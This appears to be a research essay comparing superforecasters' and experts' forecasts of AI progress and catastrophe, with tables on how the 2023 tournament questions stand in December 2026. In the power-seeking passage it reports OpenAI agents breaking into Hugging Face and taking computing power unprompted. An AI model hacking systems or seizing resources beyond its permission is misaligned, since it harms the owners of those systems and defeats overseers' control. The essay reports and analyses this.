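Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

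| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result came in July 2025, five years before the experts' median date of 2030 and ten before the superforecasters' date of 2035.

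Climate technology, by contrast, advanced more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, which is partly why the two groups' overall scores were so close. The AI experts' better record could therefore reflect insight into AI or just the optimism that specialists often have about their own field.

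Forecasters seem to have kept underestimating AI since then, though not on everything. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters again underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecasts were about right on tests of AI research engineering and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two others. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where models scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

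### Whether accuracy goes with a view of the risk

FRI divided the tournament's participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their forecasts of various disasters by 2100. The more accurate groups didn't consistently give higher or lower forecasts. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

How much this rules out depends on how many people the analysis covered. If it covered all 169 tournament participants, it had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21 at the usual 5% threshold. If it covered 100, which may be nearer the number who answered enough questions, the correlation would have to be about 0.28 for the same chance. The true correlation could also be stronger than the measured one, because luck affects scores on 38 questions. If luck accounted for half of the variation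 in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21. The tournament is therefore good evidence against a strong link between accuracy and views on risk, but it could have missed a modest one.

The scores also combined AI with energy and weapons. Someone deciding whom to trust about AI might give more weight to the four AI results, where the experts did better. As a rough calculation, suppose an observer trusts the AI experts and the superforecasters equally and averages their median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3% and 0.38%. The average is 1.7%. On a typical one of the four AI results, the experts gave what happened about 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise than as four. By Bayes' rule, the observer should then give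 the experts 74% of the weight and the superforecasters 26%, which raises the average to 2.3%.

If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts by about 65 to one, and the average would be almost 3%. This reasoning can't move the average much further, because it can only bring the observer closer to a forecast that one of the groups already holds.

The calculation also assumes, with little evidence, that whoever is better at predicting test scores is equally likely to be better at predicting extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting skill covers geopolitical questions with answers within two years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered that research, and others found that experts forecasting 25 years ahead could still beat simple extrapolation on some types of question. They were much less accurate than when forecasting two years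 ahead, though, and nobody has tested forecasts made 75 years ahead.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, goes further by arguing that no probability of extinction from AI comes from a validated method, so policymakers shouldn't treat one like an ordinary forecast. On this view, a good record of forecasting benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's next benchmark forecast, but little reason to trust their probability of extinction. The essay accepts that forecasts are useful in general, and mentions that Narayanan advises one of FRI's projects.

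That seems too strict, because some people's long-run forecasts depend on how fast they think AI will improve. Progress since 2022 has weakened the argument of a skeptic who put the risk at 0.1% because AI would take a century to become powerful, but it has barely affected the argument of one who gave the same number because killing everyone is very hard. So the record should count more against some skeptics than others, depending on their reasons.

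There may also be few future chances to learn which group forecasts more accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later survey in which the two groups again mostly agreed about near-term progress. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

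### The 2023 questions in December 2026

Participants in the 2023 experiment estimated the chance that, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar reward. An AI would count as responsible if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. The median skeptic's estimate was 20%, and the median concerned participant's was 10%. The skeptics' median was higher on only four of the 37 questions, including this one.

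Pending a formal verdict, AI has helped solve a Millennium Prize problem. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on Hilbert's list of problems. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Such a result looked some way off in 2025, when experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

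The participants had said that such an achievement would hardly affect their forecasts of catastrophe. The question scored 0.29% of the maximum value of information (VOI) for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic. The skeptics' median forecast was 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no. The concerned group's medians were 20% for yes and 23.75% for no. Both are below the group's starting median of 25%, so we can't tell from them whether a typical member would become more or less worried.

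However, the participants assumed only that AI would solve such a problem before 2030. A solution in 2026 is stronger evidence of fast progress than one in late 2029, but a question with a single deadline doesn't distinguish between them, and the researchers didn't ask how an early solution would change the participants' forecasts.

Several other questions are close to an answer, or depend on how someone reads the rules:

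| By 2030, will… | Chance of a yes in 2023 (skeptics / concerned) | Skeptics' P(U) after a yes / no | Concerned group's P(U) after a yes / no | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI be responsible for solving a famous mathematical problem? | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% | in effect, yes |
| AI forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters? | 19% / 33% | 0.20% / 0.10% | 26% / 21% | close, but the test is in 2030 |
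| AI reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code? | 70% / 65% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 25% / 16% | depends on "reliably" |
| developers try to disable an expensive AI because it sought power? | 5% / 30% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% / 18% | behavior seen, shutdown unclear |
| the US require testing of AI systems before deployment? | 10% / 80% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 21% / 21% | not formally |
| AI cause over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days? | 3% / 17% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 32% / 22% | no |

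AI forecasting has improved quickly. In July 2026, FRI announced that the best AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that makes such systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI as equal to or better than top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The 2023 question has a stricter standard, because the AI has to beat the median of ten superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

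The power-seeking question is the most interesting of those with an unclear outcome, because it was among the most informative for the skeptics. Its list of qualifying behavior includes hacking and taking over a large amount of computing power without being told to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 appear to meet that condition. But the developers must also have tried to disable or destroy the system in response, and it's unclear whether stopping some agents while keeping the underlying model counts. If it does, the concerned participants' 30% forecast will look much better than the skeptics' 5%.

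A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the US government early access to top models. The government then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of them for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. But the 2023 question on mandatory testing was about a regulation that requires it, so a voluntary framework doesn't count.

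It is too early to judge from these questions which side was better at forecasting. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline, so the earliest answers will tend to favor whoever expected more to happen. The Olympiad question had a similar bias, since it could be settled in 2025 only because AI won gold so soon. Seven of the 37 questions can't resolve before 2030 because they depend on a poll, a test or an economic figure from around that date. So far, the skeptics have done better on mathematics, and the concerned participants may turn out to have done better on power-seeking.

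### Timelines have moved more than forecasts of catastrophe

After news about what AI can do, people readily change their timelines, as their expectations about when AI will reach some level of ability are often called. They seem to change their forecasts of catastrophe much less.

Between two surveys by the research group AI Impacts, forecasts of AI capabilities shifted sharply, but the median forecast of catastrophe did not change. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. The median chance of AI causing extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% both times. The surveys drew on different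 groups of researchers, so the results don't prove whether individuals changed their minds.

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of surveys that can track individuals' forecasts over time. The panelists are AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, FRI for the first time repeated a question from the opening survey of summer 2025. For that question, panelists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

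The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the small gap between the groups halved in about nine months. About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one point and 11% fell by more than one point.

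This is the best repeated measurement of the same people, but it doesn't measure danger, because a technology can matter as much as agriculture and still be good for nearly everyone. The superforecasters had become more impressed by AI, yet in the same survey 70% of them expected its effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

The superforecasters also now expect slightly faster progress than the experts. FRI asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The superforecasters' median date was 2028 and the experts' was 2030. FRI defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. Among people supposing that it arrives this century, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In the 2022 tournament, the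 experts were the ones who expected faster progress. The LEAP experts are a different and broader group, so this doesn't show that the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the people they argued with in 2022. But it does show that a group can expect fast progress without becoming the more worried one.

When the survey opened on April 20, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% reliability took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a model from Anthropic that reached 3.1 hours.

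The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of catastrophe forecasts uses two different groups of experts. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP panelists about the same outcome as in the 2022 tournament, AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. It also asked for their forecasts if AI progress by 2030 was slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, or rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The figures below come from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), except the forecast with no scenario, which comes from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

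| Experts' median forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP's experts gave lower risk forecasts for 2050 than the tournament's experts had given four years earlier, although AI had beaten nearly everyone's expectations in between. This is probably because FRI asked different experts. Many of the tournament's experts came from circles that already took existential risk seriously, and LEAP recruited more widely. Even when supposing rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a lower figure for 2100 than the tournament's AI experts gave unconditionally. The panels differ so much that we could not detect a moderate change in experts' views by comparing them.

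None of these surveys asked the same people the same question about catastrophe before and after the milestones of 2025 and 2026. The 2023 experiment did record individuals' forecasts twice, but only two months apart. So nobody has measured well whether early milestones changed long-run forecasts of catastrophe. The available figures rule out a dramatic rise among experts in general, such as a median that jumped from a few percent to 20%, but they don't rule out a doubling.

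The LEAP scenarios suggest that the overall speed of progress matters more than any one achievement. The experts' forecast for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. A forecaster who held both of those views and thought the two scenarios equally likely would forecast 6% today, and learning which scenario came true would be worth about 7% of the maximum VOI. That is well above the 2.43% that the concerned group's best near-term question scored in 2023. The comparison favors the scenarios because it leaves out moderate progress, which would lower the score. Still, a scenario combines dozens of milestones, and people may reasonably respond to the combination even if they would have dismissed each milestone alone.

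### Why a steady forecast is hard to interpret

Even a perfect series of surveys could show no change in forecasts when forecasters did respond to the news. One reason is that the same period can bring both evidence of danger and evidence that society is responding to it. Suppose a forecaster at 20% sees a leap in AI ability that is 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and raises the forecast to 27%. If governments then react in a way that is 1.5 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming, the forecast returns to 20%. A yearly survey would miss both changes if they happened between rounds.

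Both optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel thought faster progress would increase the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before a larger one could happen. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven disaster would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance.

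The fixed deadline also makes the forecasts harder to compare. The tournament's AI experts put the risk at 0.35% for the roughly eight years to the end of 2030. The LEAP experts gave almost the same figure for the remaining four and a half years. If nothing else had changed, the forecast should have fallen as years passed without a catastrophe, so a steady figure can mean that experts saw more risk in each remaining year.

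The meaning of "caused by AI" can also change over time. The median LEAP expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some panelists gave AI a large share because they thought it was becoming part of every path to disaster, including war and engineered disease. As AI spreads, more disasters would count as AI disasters, so forecasts of AI catastrophe could rise without the world becoming more dangerous.

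Small differences in wording can change forecasts more than years of news. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when AI could fully automate every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the answers should have been similar, but they were 2047 and 2116. That 69-year difference is more than five times the shift in the first answer since 2022. The survey's median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI was 5%, but the median was 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. The 10% should have been no higher than the 5%, because the broader question already includes cases where humans can't control AI.

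The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies between surveys. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The LEAP experts' forecast of 0.3% by 2030 is more than thirty times lower, but LEAP defines a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths, and the experts in the MIT study almost certainly had smaller disasters in mind. Anyone who compared the two results by date could wrongly conclude that expert concern had risen or fallen sharply.

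The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made a subtler mistake with LEAP's first survey. It asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, and first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. These can differ. If all the panelists were certain that AI in 2030 would fall exactly between two descriptions, they would predict a 50–50 split despite having no uncertainty about AI. FRI corrected its wording after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

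FRI's Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, avoids some of these problems by using language models instead of people. On this public dashboard, several leading models forecast AI disasters of different sizes, and FRI can ask them the same question, in the same words, as often as it likes. The smallest disasters covered would kill around a thousand people, so events will also settle some of the forecasts. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that this may tell us something about the larger risks.

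The dashboard has the same problem as a changing panel, because FRI will presumably replace the models as better ones appear. The models have a good record only on ordinary questions, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on conditional ones in FRI's tests about a year earlier. But the dashboard's timing is useful, because it has forecasts from both before and after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October, the month before the proof, Harford reported that the models put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.
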